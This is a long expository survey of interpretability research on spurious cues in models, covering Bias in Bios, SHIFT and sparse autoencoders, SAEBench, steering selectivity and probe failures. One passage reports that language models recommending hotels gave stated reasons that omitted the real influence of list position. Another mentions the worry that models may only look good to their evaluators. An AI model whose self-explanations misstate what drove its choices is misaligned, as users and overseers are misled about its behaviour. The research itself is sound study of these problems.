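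It is harder to judge how much of this is real discovery. The patterns for sentence pairs included overlapping words and negation, which researchers had documented years earlier, and the language model may have encountered that work in training. Ravuru and Srivastava chose BERT and RoBERTa because earlier work had established some of the cues these models rely on. The result is stronger for a dataset of online comments labelled for toxicity. The method's ten patterns covered six of the eight demographic identities that annotators had marked, without access to those annotations, while a simple search for predictive words found only insults.

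The method can't find cues that are difficult to express as a program. Ravuru and Srivastava list topic, style and other semantic cues among those it misses, so it would probably miss a smell model's reliance on praise for the taste. The edits may also change more than the intended pattern. When several patterns occur together, GPT-4o removes them all, so Δ*p* can overstate how much each contributes.

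### A visual feature whose correlation reverses

Even for a suspected cue, a correlation between the cue and the model's outputs can point the wrong way. Suppose a model's output is *A* − 0.5*B*, where *A* and *B* are two visual features with mean 0 and variance 1. Increasing *B* lowers the output. But if *A* and *B* have a correlation of 0.8 in the images used for testing, the covariance between *B* and the output is

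0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3,

which is positive. An auditor who only compared images with outputs would conclude that *B* raises the score.

In *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026) created this situation deliberately. They took a model that accepts images and text and fine-tuned it on simple pictures with two features, such as colour and shape. One feature correlated positively with the label throughout, but the other had a correlation of −0.8 in training and a positive one in the test images. Their method identified the second feature's true, negative effect in 92% of 60 runs, compared with 18% for a method based only on correlations with the output.

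Their method uses a separate model to estimate how strongly each image shows each of thousands of concepts, mostly common English words. It then fits a direction *v* in the target model's activations for each concept, and averages the gradient of the answer's score *S* along it:

importance = average of (∇*S* · *v*).

The method failed on position features, such as left or right, so the researchers left these out of the reversal test. For two other pairs, the expected concept names did not score as important, and the researchers used substitutes such as "loops" for hollow shapes. An auditor looking for an unknown cue would have no list of correct answers to show that a substitute was needed.

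On photographs of skin lesions, the method ranked "tattoo" and "purpura" among the concepts that raised the predicted chance of cancer. The images that activated these concepts most strongly showed blue or purple ink, the same kind of cue as the surgical ink in D'Amour and colleagues' example. Janizek and colleagues then drew similar dots on generated pictures of plain skin, and the predicted chance of cancer rose. This happened for darker skin with or without example cases in the prompt, but for lighter skin only without them. The method had predicted this difference, and the dependence on the prompt was a new finding. The concept names alone would have been misleading, so someone had to look at the images and then test whether the ink affected the prediction.

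### Asking the model for its reasons

Language models can also explain their own choices, and these explanations could in principle mention a cue that nobody had thought of. *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (Baig, Gillani and Ali, 2026) compared the reasons that twelve models gave for their choices with what actually changed those choices. In each trial, a model chose one of five fictional hotels and gave a short reason. The researchers randomised each hotel's guest rating, price, number of reviews, place in the list and other attributes independently, so hotels with high ratings were no more likely to have high prices, as they may be in real life.

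Raising the rating from 3.9 to 4.7 increased the chance of a recommendation by 31.6 percentage points, and raising the price from $129 to $249 reduced it by 30.0. An environmental certificate added 11.6 points. Moving a hotel from first to last in the list reduced its chance by 3.7 points on average, although one model favoured the first hotel by about 26 points.

To compare these effects with the stated reasons, Baig and colleagues calculated each attribute's largest effect as a share of the total (for list position, 3.7 out of 88.7 points, or 4.1%) and counted how often each model's reasons mentioned each attribute. The rank correlation between mentions and effects ranged from 0.59 to 0.85, with a median of about 0.69. The reasons were therefore informative, but the measure is coarse because it ranks only eight attributes and counts a passing mention as much as the main reason for a choice.

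The mismatches between measured effects and stated reasons matter more for finding proxies. Belonging to a hotel chain accounted for 2.0% of the total effect but appeared in up to 55% of one model's reasons. List position, which is unrelated to a hotel's quality, appeared in at most 0.7% of reasons. Asking for the reason before the choice changed the measured effects by no more than 0.8 points, so it didn't remove the bias. Baig and colleagues could measure the influence of list position because they chose in advance to vary it. Someone who read only the models' reasons would have had almost no cause to suspect that influence.

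## Biographies in which gender and profession coincide

The restaurant edits and inserted cues work because researchers could produce inputs on which the possible targets differ. Developers may have no such inputs. Researchers now commonly study this situation with a collection of online biographies.

For *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) collected 397,340 English biographies from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, by searching for lines that begin with a name and a job title, such as "Nancy Lee is a registered nurse". The occupation in that sentence is the label, and a classifier has to predict it from the rest of the text. The pronouns provide a second label, gender, which the researchers treated as binary while noting that this leaves some people out. The 28 occupations range in size from 118,400 professors to 1,406 rappers.

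Gender and occupation are correlated in these biographies, and classifiers make use of that. Women are 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data. A simple classifier based on which words appear recognised 71% of the male surgeons but only 54.5% of the female ones. The share of women among the surgeons it recognised was therefore

(0.146 × 0.545) / (0.146 × 0.545 + 0.854 × 0.71) ≈ 11.6%.

Deleting first names and gendered pronouns from the biographies narrowed the gaps between men and women and left overall accuracy about the same. But a network trained to guess gender from the remaining text was still right 68.2% of the time, on a sample with equal numbers of men and women in every occupation, because words like "husband" and "women" indicated gender. The occupation classifier also gave more weight to "women" once the pronouns were gone, so deleting the most obvious signs of a proxy can make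 a model rely more on subtler ones.

### Two classifiers that give the same answers

The full dataset contains many disagreement inputs, because some nurses are men and some professors are women. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) removed these from the training set, leaving only male professors and female nurses. Gender and profession are therefore perfectly correlated in training, so a classifier for either one would get every training example right. For testing, they kept equal numbers of male professors, male nurses, female professors and female nurses.

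Samuel Marks, the paper's first author, treats this as one case of a general problem, *discriminating behaviourally identical classifiers*. Two classifiers *C*₁ and *C*₂ are behaviourally identical on a set of inputs if *C*₁(*x*) = *C*₂(*x*) for every *x* in the set. In this problem, only one of them reaches its answers in the intended way, and investigators must work out which will be more accurate on the full range of inputs. They may examine the classifiers' activations, but they never get a labelled input on which the two differ.

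In the hard form of the problem, investigators have only ambiguous inputs from the task. In the relaxed form, they also have disagreement inputs without labels, such as biographies of male nurses that don't give the occupation. In both forms, they can use unrelated text, including the underlying language model's training data. Lee and colleagues' multi-headed method starts from the relaxed form, but it needs a few labels, which aren't available in Marks's problem.

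Marks is concerned that people may become unable to tell from outputs alone whether a model behaves well or only looks good to its evaluators. For classifiers, the problem is easier to state because "the same output" has an exact meaning.

### How SHIFT works

Marks and colleagues proposed SHIFT (Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming), a method for the hard form. They tried it on Pythia-70M, a language model with about 70 million parameters. They averaged the activations from the model's second-to-last layer over all the words in a biography, then trained a linear classifier on the averages without changing the language model.

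On the balanced set, the classifier's answers matched gender 87.4% of the time and profession 61.9% of the time. These two figures are enough to work out how it behaved on each half of the set. Let *a* be its accuracy on the ambiguous half (male professors and female nurses), and let *d* be the share of the disagreement half (female professors and male nurses) on which it follows profession. Then

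profession accuracy = (*a* + *d*)/2,

gender accuracy = (*a* + 1 − *d*)/2.

Solving these gives *a* ≈ 99.3% and *d* ≈ 24.5%. The classifier was almost always correct on the kind of biography it had trained on, but when gender and profession implied different labels, its predictions matched gender about three times out of four.

SHIFT tries to find and fix this without the balanced set:

1. Use sparse autoencoders to express the language model's activations as features. Marks and colleagues had trained SAEs for many parts of the network on about 2 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from The Pile, a large collection of general text.
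2. Estimate how much each feature contributes to the classifier's accuracy on the ambiguous biographies, and keep the most influential features.
3. Look at each of these features and decide whether it is relevant to the task.
4. Ablate the irrelevant ones by setting them to zero.
5. Optionally, retrain the linear classifier on the same ambiguous biographies.

The second step needs a shortcut, because switching off thousands of features one at a time would be slow. Let *m* be the classifier's loss, −log *C*(*y* | *x*), which is small when it gives the correct label a high probability. Ablation changes a feature's value from *f* to 0, so a first estimate of the effect on the loss is

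effect ≈ (0 − *f*) × ∂*m*/∂*f*.

The researchers added up these effects over the words of each biography and averaged over biographies. With their threshold, 67 features remained.

To interpret a feature, they read the passages from The Pile that activated it most strongly and checked which words became more or less likely when they ablated it. One feature responded to words about women and made "husband" and "née" more likely, so they removed it. Another responded to "RN" and "nurse", so they kept it. They judged 55 of the 67 features irrelevant to profession, mostly because these concerned gender. That alone was good evidence that the classifier relied on a proxy, but the count doesn't show how heavily, because some features matter much more than others.

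The last column of this table applies the formula for *d* to the reported accuracies:

| Classifier | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy | Follows profession when the two disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.5% |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3% | 60.1% | 73.2% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 84.5% |
| SHIFT, retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 91.1% |
| Ablating 55 features chosen with balanced data | 88.5% | 54.3% | 84.2% |
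| Ablating 55 neurons chosen with balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 52.3% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 93.6% |

Ablation produced most of the improvement in profession accuracy. Retraining then brought the classifier level with one trained on balanced data, even though the retraining used only male professors and female nurses. Profession accuracy was the same when the researchers chose features by their own judgement as when they used labels from the balanced set to choose the 55 features with the most influence on gender accuracy.

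They could not do the same with individual neurons, because they couldn't tell what the neurons responded to. Machine-learning researchers rated how interpretable the most influential units for this task were, and gave the neurons an average of 36.0 out of 100 and the SAE features 81.5. Even using the balanced set to choose neurons worked much less well.

The concept bottleneck is a simpler baseline that doesn't use SAEs. It measures the similarity between a biography's representation and those of 20 keywords, such as "hospital", "triage", "tenure" and "dissertation", then classifies the biography from the 20 similarity scores. Someone has to list evidence for the intended target, rather than recognise evidence for anything else as in SHIFT.

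### Where the feature labels come from

One objection is that SHIFT may not solve the hard form, because the researchers interpreted the features using The Pile, which presumably contains male nurses and female professors. Gender and profession do not always coincide in that text, so a feature that responds to women in general looks different from one that responds only to female nurses. On this view, the interpretation step used disagreement inputs, which puts SHIFT closer to the relaxed form.

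Marks replied that he strongly expects the features would be about as easy to interpret from the ambiguous biographies alone. Some features respond only to female pronouns, which a person would also notice in biographies of female nurses. Those biographies couldn't rule out that such a feature responds to female pronouns only when they refer to a nurse, but he considers that far-fetched. He accepts that similar hypotheses could be harder to dismiss with larger models and subtler behaviour.

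The reply is plausible for this dataset because different words indicate gender and profession, even though the two coincide across biographies. If every biography containing "she" also contains "triage", a person can still see which of the two words activates a feature. However, the SAEs also learned from The Pile. An SAE trained only on the ambiguous biographies might not have separated the two concepts as well, since correlation between concepts can degrade the features that an SAE learns.

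A later experiment suggests that much of the proxy was in single words. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, repeated the test on Pythia-70M with different sets of SAEs. Ablating gender features throughout the network raised profession accuracy from 59% to 88%. Ablating them only in the embedding, the first step, which turns each word into numbers before the model takes the surrounding words into account, raised it to 86%. Ablating features of individual words was therefore enough for most of the improvement, and deleting gendered words from the text might have achieved much of it. This makes the biographies a fairly easy test, because a proxy that depended on the meaning of whole sentences could not be removed by finding particular words.

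### Knowing which features are irrelevant

SHIFT doesn't require anyone to think of the proxy beforehand. Someone who had never considered gender would still come across dozens of features for pronouns and female names. But they would then have to decide, without help from the method, that gender is irrelevant to the task.

Deciding whether to remove a feature is easy for pronouns but harder for evidence that bears on both gender and profession. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that men and women may specialise in different areas within an occupation, which could explain some of the gender information left after pronouns are removed. For example, a feature that responds to work on maternity wards would be legitimate evidence that someone is a nurse, but it may also indicate that the nurse is a woman. Keeping it could leave some of the gender proxy in place, while removing it would discard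 part of the intended signal.

In other cases, the person may be unable to tell the targets apart. Marks expects SHIFT to fail completely at separating a feature for what is true from one for what well-informed people believe, because the inputs that activate them could look the same. SHIFT has a person judge the classifier's features instead of the classifier as a whole, so it helps only if the features are easier to judge.

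### Automating the judgement

In their 2024 paper, Karvonen and colleagues replaced the person with a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They gave it five passages that activated a feature and the five words that the feature most promoted, and it rated from 0 to 4 how closely the feature related to each concept. Its agreement with the researchers' own labels was moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession. They had adjusted the prompt using 60 examples they labelled themselves, so agreement on new features might be lower.

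They also tried a faster way to choose features, which uses a probe trained to predict gender. A feature's score is

(*v* · *P*) × (mean activation for one gender − mean activation for the other),

where *v* is the feature's direction in the activations and *P* is the probe's direction. The score is large when a feature pushes the probe's output strongly and is more active for one gender than for the other. The features with the largest scores, positive or negative, are the ones to ablate.

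Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, made this version one of eight tests for comparing SAEs, under the name *spurious correlation removal*. The result is a share of the possible improvement:

*S* = (*A*(ablated) − *A*(base)) / (*A*(oracle) − *A*(base)).

Here *A*(base) is the biased classifier's accuracy on the intended label, *A*(ablated) is its accuracy after ablation, and *A*(oracle) is the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on that label. The original SHIFT experiment would score (88.5 − 61.9)/(93.0 − 61.9) ≈ 0.86 without retraining.

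The benchmark uses four pairs of occupations, including surgeons and psychologists, and four pairs of Amazon product categories, for which the proxy is the review's sentiment. The researchers trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs. In their main comparison, on the language model Gemma-2-2B, they ablated 20 features at a time, few enough for a person to realistically inspect.

Matryoshka SAEs did best. They learn both broad and narrow features, so a general feature for gender can exist alongside more specific ones. For most other designs, scores fell as the number of features grew from about 4,000 to 65,000. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that larger SAEs split a concept into many narrow features, so removing 20 of them leaves much of the concept intact. The larger SAEs reconstructed activations better and had features that were easier to describe, so the problem would not have shown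 up in either of these usual measures. Matryoshka SAEs did not show the same advantage on a smaller model, Pythia-160M.

The text used to train an SAE also matters. In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) gave a search system five biographies, retrieved 8 million tokens of similar text from The Pile, and trained existing SAEs further on that text. When they used the new SAEs in SHIFT, accuracy on the worst-performing of the four groups rose by 12.5%. However, they used gender labels on the balanced set to choose which features to ablate, so nobody had to recognise the proxy from the features.

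The same limitation applies to SAEBench. Building its probe requires knowing what the proxy is and which examples have it. A high score shows that an SAE represents gender in a few features that can be removed without losing much information about profession, but not that someone who had only the ambiguous biographies would have found those features or known to remove them.

### The same model can learn either target

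Karvonen and colleagues had to reverse the test for some classifiers. On Pythia-70M, their classifier for professors and nurses was slightly more accurate for gender (77%) than for profession (72%). On Gemma-2-2B, it was much more accurate for profession (86%) than for gender (64%). That left little gender bias to remove, so they ablated profession features instead and measured the improvement in predicting gender. This is a reasonable way to test whether an SAE separates two concepts, but it means that a good score can come from removing the intended target.

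Training settings also changed the balance between gender and profession. When the batch size (the number of examples used for each adjustment to the classifier) was large, the Gemma classifier's accuracy for gender was below 55%. Smaller batches gave a more even mixture of the two. High learning rates made the outcome vary more.

Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, also trained a classifier on Gemma-2-2B, but theirs favoured gender, scoring 79.5% for gender and 69.6% for profession. By the formula for *d*, it followed profession on about 40% of the disagreement inputs, compared with 72% for the classifier that Karvonen and colleagues trained. Yet both would have been right on at least 99% of the ambiguous biographies, so they behave almost identically on those inputs. Nobody set out to make the two classifiers differ on the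 others.

### Larger models and simpler baselines

Yin and colleagues also tested SHIFT on Gemma-2-9B, a model with more than a hundred times as many parameters as Pythia-70M. They compared it with their own method, CircuitLasso, which changes how the influential features are found. CircuitLasso fits a linear model that predicts the label from the SAE features and penalises the size of its weights:

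minimise: prediction loss + λ Σ |*w*ⱼ|.

The penalty sets most weights to zero, and a person then inspects the features with the largest remaining weights and picks out the gender features by hand. On Gemma-2-9B this took 107 seconds, compared with 908 for SHIFT, not counting the person's time. SHIFT ranks features by their estimated effect on the existing classifier, while a regression on the label finds features that predict the label, whether or not the existing classifier uses them.

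| Profession accuracy on balanced data | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 69.6% | 70.8% |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3% | 90.1% | 94.7% |
| Probe on a few SAE features | 84.0% | 90.5% | 95.0% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 72.8% | 77.1% |
| SHIFT, retrained | 93.1% | 94.2% | 96.0% |
| CircuitLasso | 90.5% | 77.5% | 81.5% |
| CircuitLasso, retrained | 94.2% | 95.1% | 96.9% |
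| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 95.1% | 95.7% |

Ablation alone worked much less well on the larger models. On Gemma-2-9B, SHIFT reduced gender accuracy to 52.8%, close to chance, but raised profession accuracy to only 77.1%. Retraining the linear classifier, an optional last step in the original method, was now essential and raised profession accuracy to 96.0%. The information about profession must have survived the ablation, and the old classifier was probably just poorly adjusted to activations with so many features missing.

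Retrained SHIFT's lead over the concept bottleneck, a simple baseline, also shrank, from 9.8 points on Pythia-70M to 1.3 points on Gemma-2-9B. Developers who only want a classifier that predicts profession can do nearly as well with the concept bottleneck's list of 20 keywords, without inspecting any features. But the concept bottleneck is a new classifier, so it doesn't show what the old one relied on. SHIFT's list of influential features does, though these accuracies don't measure how useful that list is for diagnosis.

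### Reversing the gender cue

A balanced test set has as many ambiguous inputs as disagreement inputs, so a classifier that relies entirely on gender scores 50% on profession. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) used a harsher test in which every biography is a disagreement input. They took ten pairs of professions, one mostly male and one mostly female, such as DJ and nurse. All the DJs in the test data were women and all the nurses were men, so a classifier that relies entirely on gender would score 0%.

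The training data were less extreme than a set containing only male professors and female nurses. Gender matched the profession's usual gender in 99% of one group of training biographies and 80% of the other. The researchers also made 25% of the labels wrong. If they did this before arranging the genders, as they did with the cues in another experiment, then gender agreed with the recorded label about 90% of the time and the true profession agreed with it only 75% of the time, so training for accuracy would favour gender.

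Ordinary training averaged 43.4% test accuracy across the ten pairs. Invariance training, which penalises reliance on cues whose usefulness varies between the two groups, raised it to 78.8%. Both methods trained only a linear classifier on top of DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model that the researchers left unchanged, so the difference came from the training objective.

Classifiers relied on gender more when the professions were alike. Ordinary training averaged 28.3% on the five pairs with the most similar meanings and 58.4% on the five least similar. It scored 8.4% for attorneys and paralegals, meaning its answers matched gender more than nine times out of ten. It scored 77.3% for rappers and paralegals, presumably because rappers' biographies mention albums and paralegals' rarely do. One exception is rappers and psychologists, who are among the least similar pairs but on whom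 ordinary training scored only 39.8%.

An accuracy near 50% on reversed data can be hard to interpret on its own. Invariance training raised accuracy for attorneys and paralegals to 47.1%, the largest remaining failure. That classifier might be guessing, or it might be following gender about half the time and profession the other half. Its accuracy on ambiguous biographies would distinguish these explanations, since a classifier that guesses would get half of them right and one that uses both cues would get nearly all of them right.

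Invariance training also needs more information than Marks's problem allows. Its training data included labelled examples of female professors and male nurses, which made up 1% of one group and 20% of the other. If both groups had contained only male professors and female nurses, the penalty would not have pushed the classifier to use profession rather than gender.

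## Sentences with an adjustable correlation between concepts

In the biographies, researchers had to take the correlation they found online or make it perfect by leaving out every male nurse and female professor. To find out how much correlation an interpretability method can tolerate, they need to set it themselves. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, did this with artificial sentences. They wrote a grammar that generates labelled text and used it to produce 382,459 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences. Every sentence has four labels:

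- **Voice:** active or passive
- **Tense:** present or past
- **Sentiment:** positive, neutral or negative
- **Domain:** news, science, fantasy or other

The sentence "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is in the active voice and present tense, has positive sentiment, and is about science. In the main experiments, the researchers correlated positive sentiment with science in the training sentences, setting the correlation to values from 0 to 1. The two are uncorrelated in the test sentences, which therefore include many disagreement inputs, such as negative sentences about science and positive sentences about fantasy.

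Mueller and colleagues trained probes and several kinds of SAE on the activations that these sentences produced in two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, but did not retrain the language models. The experiment therefore tests whether probes and SAEs can separate two concepts that are strongly correlated in their training data, not which target a language model has learned.

### Scoring the match between features and concepts

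The *mean correlation coefficient* (MCC) measures how well single features match the labels. For each label *z*ⱼ, such as "about science", the researchers find the feature *f*ⱼ whose activation correlates with it most strongly in the training data. They then average the correlations of these features with their labels in the test data:

MCC = (1/*n*) Σ *r*(*f*ⱼ, *z*ⱼ).

For probes, the probe's output takes the place of the feature.

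The uncorrelated test set makes it much easier to distinguish a feature for one concept from a feature that mixes two. Let *s* stand for science and *t* for positive sentiment, each scaled to mean 0 and variance 1, with correlation *r*. A feature that responds equally to both, *f* = *s* + *t*, has a correlation of √((1 + *r*)/2) with each. At *r* = 0.9 that is 0.97, so the feature looks like an almost perfect science feature. On uncorrelated sentences, its correlation with science falls to 0.71. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) prove in *Who Guards the Guardians?* that the MCC can approach 1 for such mixed features when the labels in the test data are highly correlated.

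Two further scores show how the concepts are spread over the features. The researchers train classifiers to predict each concept from all the features, and record the importance *R*ᵢⱼ of feature *i* for concept *j*. The importances for each concept add up to 1. *Disentanglement* is high when a feature is useful for only one concept, and *completeness* is high when a concept depends on only one feature:

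*D*ᵢ = 1 + Σⱼ *p*ᵢⱼ log *p*ᵢⱼ,

*C*ⱼ = 1 + Σᵢ *R*ᵢⱼ log *R*ᵢⱼ.

Here *p*ᵢⱼ is the share of feature *i*'s total importance that goes to concept *j*. The base of the logarithm is the number of concepts in the first formula and the number of features in the second, which keeps both scores between 0 and 1.

Suppose there are two concepts, science and sentiment, and four features. If two features each have importance 0.5 for science and the other two each have importance 0.5 for sentiment, every feature has a disentanglement of 1, but each concept has a completeness of 0.5. If all four features matter equally for both concepts, both scores are 0.

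### What happens as the correlation rises

Probes had the highest MCC at most settings. Their scores held steady up to a correlation of 0.5, then weakened, and dropped sharply once the correlation reached 0.9. SpADE, an SAE design that makes fewer assumptions about how a model arranges its concepts, also held steady up to 0.5. Top-K SAEs, which keep only a fixed number of the most active features for each input, were among the better SAEs but were weaker on positive sentiment. The scores of *sparse shift autoencoders* (SSAEs), which train on the differences between pairs of sentences, stayed level up to a correlation of 1.0. The results were largely the same when the researchers correlated the past tense with the passive voice instead.

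A calculation for linear regression suggests why the trouble starts only at high correlations and then grows quickly. When a linear regression estimates separate weights for two inputs with correlation *r*, the variance of each weight is proportional to 1/(1 − *r*²). Compared with uncorrelated inputs, the variance is 1.3 times as large at *r* = 0.5, 5.3 times at 0.9 and about 50 times at 0.99. The probes in this experiment were logistic regressions, so this is only a rough guide. By this measure, the average pair of beer ratings, with a correlation of 0.635, should still be fairly easy to separate.

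SAEs that other researchers had trained on large amounts of ordinary text did about as well as the best SAEs trained on the generated sentences, and were much better at finding the past tense. This is encouraging for methods like SHIFT, which use SAEs trained on general text.

All the SAE designs had high disentanglement (most features seemed to respond to a single concept) but fairly low completeness (each concept was spread over many features). Probes restricted to a few SAE features generally needed about ten before their scores levelled off, and with ReLU SAEs, the simplest design, they were still improving at 50. Switching off the best feature may therefore leave much of the concept in place, as with the larger SAEs in SAEBench.

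The SAEs' high disentanglement may be partly an artefact of having thousands of features for four concepts. When Joshi, Saulus and colleagues constructed features that mixed several concepts, the features' disentanglement score rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 features per concept to about 0.80 with ten.

### The limit at full correlation

Suppose that every positive sentence is about science and every science sentence is positive, so that *s* = *t* throughout the data. Then the feature

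*f* = *ws* + (1 − *w*)*t*

takes the same values whatever *w* is. A pure science feature (*w* = 1), a pure sentiment feature (*w* = 0) and every mixture of them are indistinguishable, and more data of the same kind doesn't help. Now code the labels as 1 for yes and 0 for no, and add one positive sentence about a dragon. The feature's value for that sentence is 1 − *w*, which gives the answer directly. Mueller and colleagues note that a couple of such examples can be enough in theory, though noisy activations would require more.

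The same ambiguity affects the names people give to features. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical translation model whose training data mention only male doctors and no other men. A neuron that makes the model choose a masculine word in Spanish could mean "doctor" or "male". If it means "doctor", the model infers gender from a profession, which may be an undesirable bias, but if it means "male", the model is just expressing the gender of the person in the sentence.

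A method is *identifiable* if, given enough data, it provably recovers the true concepts, apart from their order and scale. Ordinary SAEs have no such guarantee. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2025) proves that SSAEs are identifiable, assuming that activations represent concepts linearly. In the paper's example, one text describes a pretty pink round matte frame and another describes an ugly grey round metallic one. The texts differ in three concepts (opinion, colour and texture), which need not be labelled. The SSAE is trained to represent many such differences with as few changes as possible. Features that mix concepts would make these representations less sparse, so training favours a separate feature for each concept. The proof allows concepts to be correlated, as long as no two always change together.

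This makes it puzzling that the SSAE scores stay level at a correlation of 1.0. Mueller and colleagues think the theory predicts this, but if science and positive sentiment always occur together, they also always change together. One possible explanation is that the correlation applies only to those two values, not to the whole concepts. Two news sentences can still differ only in whether they are neutral or negative, and the SSAE might learn a general sentiment direction from such pairs.

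The training data may also never have reached a correlation of 1. The paper describes adding positive sentences about science while keeping sentiment evenly spread in the other domains. A third of the sentences in those domains would then still be positive, so the correlation could not exceed √(2/3) ≈ 0.82, however many science sentences the researchers added. They say they used the closest match they could achieve, so at the higher settings they must have either removed positive sentences from the other domains or fallen short of the target correlation. In either case, the result is weak evidence that SSAEs can separate concepts without any disagreement inputs.

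### Pushing one feature changes several concepts

Everything up to this point concerns how features correlate with labels. Mueller and colleagues then steered the best feature for each concept value by setting it to five times its highest activation in training. Probes on the model's last layer measured how much this changed the log-odds of every value. The researchers defined the *selectivity* of a feature as

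selectivity = |change in its own value| / Σ |changes in the values of other concepts|.

If steering the science feature raises the log-odds of science by 2 and changes the log-odds of each of the seven values of voice, tense and sentiment by 0.5, its selectivity is 2/3.5 ≈ 0.57. A perfectly selective feature would not change those seven values, so its selectivity would be infinite.

| SAE | Correlation in training | Pythia-70M: mean | Pythia-70M: best | Gemma-2-2B: mean | Gemma-2-2B: best |
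|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.52 |
| Top-K | 0.1 | 0.84 | 1.01 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Top-K | 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.85 |
| SSAE | 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.80 |
| SSAE | 0.9 | 0.50 | 1.29 | 0.36 | 0.83 |

Steering raised the intended concept, but every mean is below 1, so the side effects typically added up to more than the intended change. Mueller and colleagues had expected high selectivity because the disentanglement scores were high. They had also expected any failures to come from features having too little effect, not from features affecting other concepts.

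Correlation in the SAE's training data doesn't seem to be the main cause of the side effects. Mean selectivity fell clearly between correlations of 0.1 and 0.9 in only one of the six comparisons, and it rose in four. Some of the side effects may come from the language models, which learned from ordinary text, where science writing has its own typical tone and grammar. Others may come from the strength of the push, which was five times a feature's normal maximum.

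However, full correlation did seem to affect samples of generated text. When the researchers used an SAE trained on uncorrelated sentences to steer Gemma towards science after the words "Once upon a time", Gemma wrote about a girl with a rare genetic disorder. With an SAE trained at full correlation, the girl was also brave. These are single examples, but the researchers report that SAEs trained at full correlation tended to change several concepts at once.

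When the researchers steered two features at once, the effect on a concept was almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, with an *R*² of at least 0.98 between prediction and result. Two features that hardly interact can therefore look like separate parts of the model, even though both change the same concepts.

### Matching a label without causing the output

A feature that matches a label may not affect the model's output, and these results show that steering isn't always enough to determine whether it does. If steering a taste feature raises the smell score that a beer model predicts, the model might be relying on taste, but steering might also have changed what the model represents about aroma. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to measure the side effects of steering too.

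Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, show that correlations generally can't reveal what an intervention will do. Let *F*(*h*) be a model's output for activations *h*, and let *u* be a direction in which the activations never vary on the observed inputs. Now consider a second model with output

*F*′(*h*) = *F*(*h*) + *u* · (*h* − *h*₁),

where *h*₁ is one of the observed activations. The added term is zero on every observed input, so all correlations between activations and outputs are the same for both models. But an edit that adds *v* to the activations changes the second model's output by an extra *u* · *v*, which can have any size and either sign.

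In one example from Guo and colleagues, Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" with probability 0.349. Ablating the feature that a statistical ranking placed first barely changed this probability, while ablating the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. Guo and colleagues picked this example afterwards as an illustration, but their broader results agree with it. They compared two ways of predicting whether ablating a feature would raise or lower the output, using four pairs of models and SAEs. Predictions from the model's gradients had the right sign in 91–97% of cases, compared with 17–35% for those from a linear probe. The probe's rate is below 50% probably because it reads only the last position in the text, so it predicts no change for a feature that is active only earlier.

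Causal tests therefore help, and they are easy to run when researchers have access to the model's internals. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues that saying a feature "controls" a capability is a causal claim and needs causal evidence. But choosing features by their causal effect doesn't make them specific. When Mueller and colleagues selected features by gradient instead of correlation, steering had much larger effects but slightly lower selectivity.

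### Probes trained without the concept

Probes might seem safer than SAE features because someone chooses the concept and supplies the labels. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, tested this with an image classifier and 148 kinds of object, by deliberately building probes for the wrong thing. For cars, the procedure is as follows:

1. Train an ordinary probe on the activations from 50 images with cars and 50 without.
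2. Run it on more images without cars and collect 50 that it wrongly labels as having one.
3. Train a second probe to distinguish those 50 images from ordinary images without cars.
4. Test both probes on new images with and without cars.

The second probe was trained without any examples of cars, so it can learn only what tends to accompany or resemble them. Averaged over all the concepts, these false-positive probes reached 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for the ordinary probes and 50% for guessing. The directions of the two probes had an average cosine similarity of 0.62 (1 would mean identical directions), while the similarity between the probes for sinks and toilets was 0.44. Visualisations suggested that the car probe responded to roads and vegetation, and that the building probe often responded to the upper corners of the image, possibly detecting sky.

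The similarity partly follows from the design, since the second probe trains on images that the first one picked out. Some false positives may also share real parts of the concept, such as the wheels of a lorry. But a separate test supports the main conclusion. When the researchers replaced the backgrounds of the test images, the ordinary probes' accuracy fell from 82.9% to 55.1%. The altered images could be harder for any probe, but the accuracy of probes trained to match the object's outline fell only from 63.3% to 59.0%.

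### Better training pairs

One remedy is to adjust the directions after training. Beards and neckties often occur together in photographs of men, so probes find similar directions for them. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) makes these directions orthogonal (perpendicular), which let the researchers add or remove one concept with less effect on the other. Mueller and colleagues' results suggest some caution, since features that don't interact can still have overlapping effects on the output.

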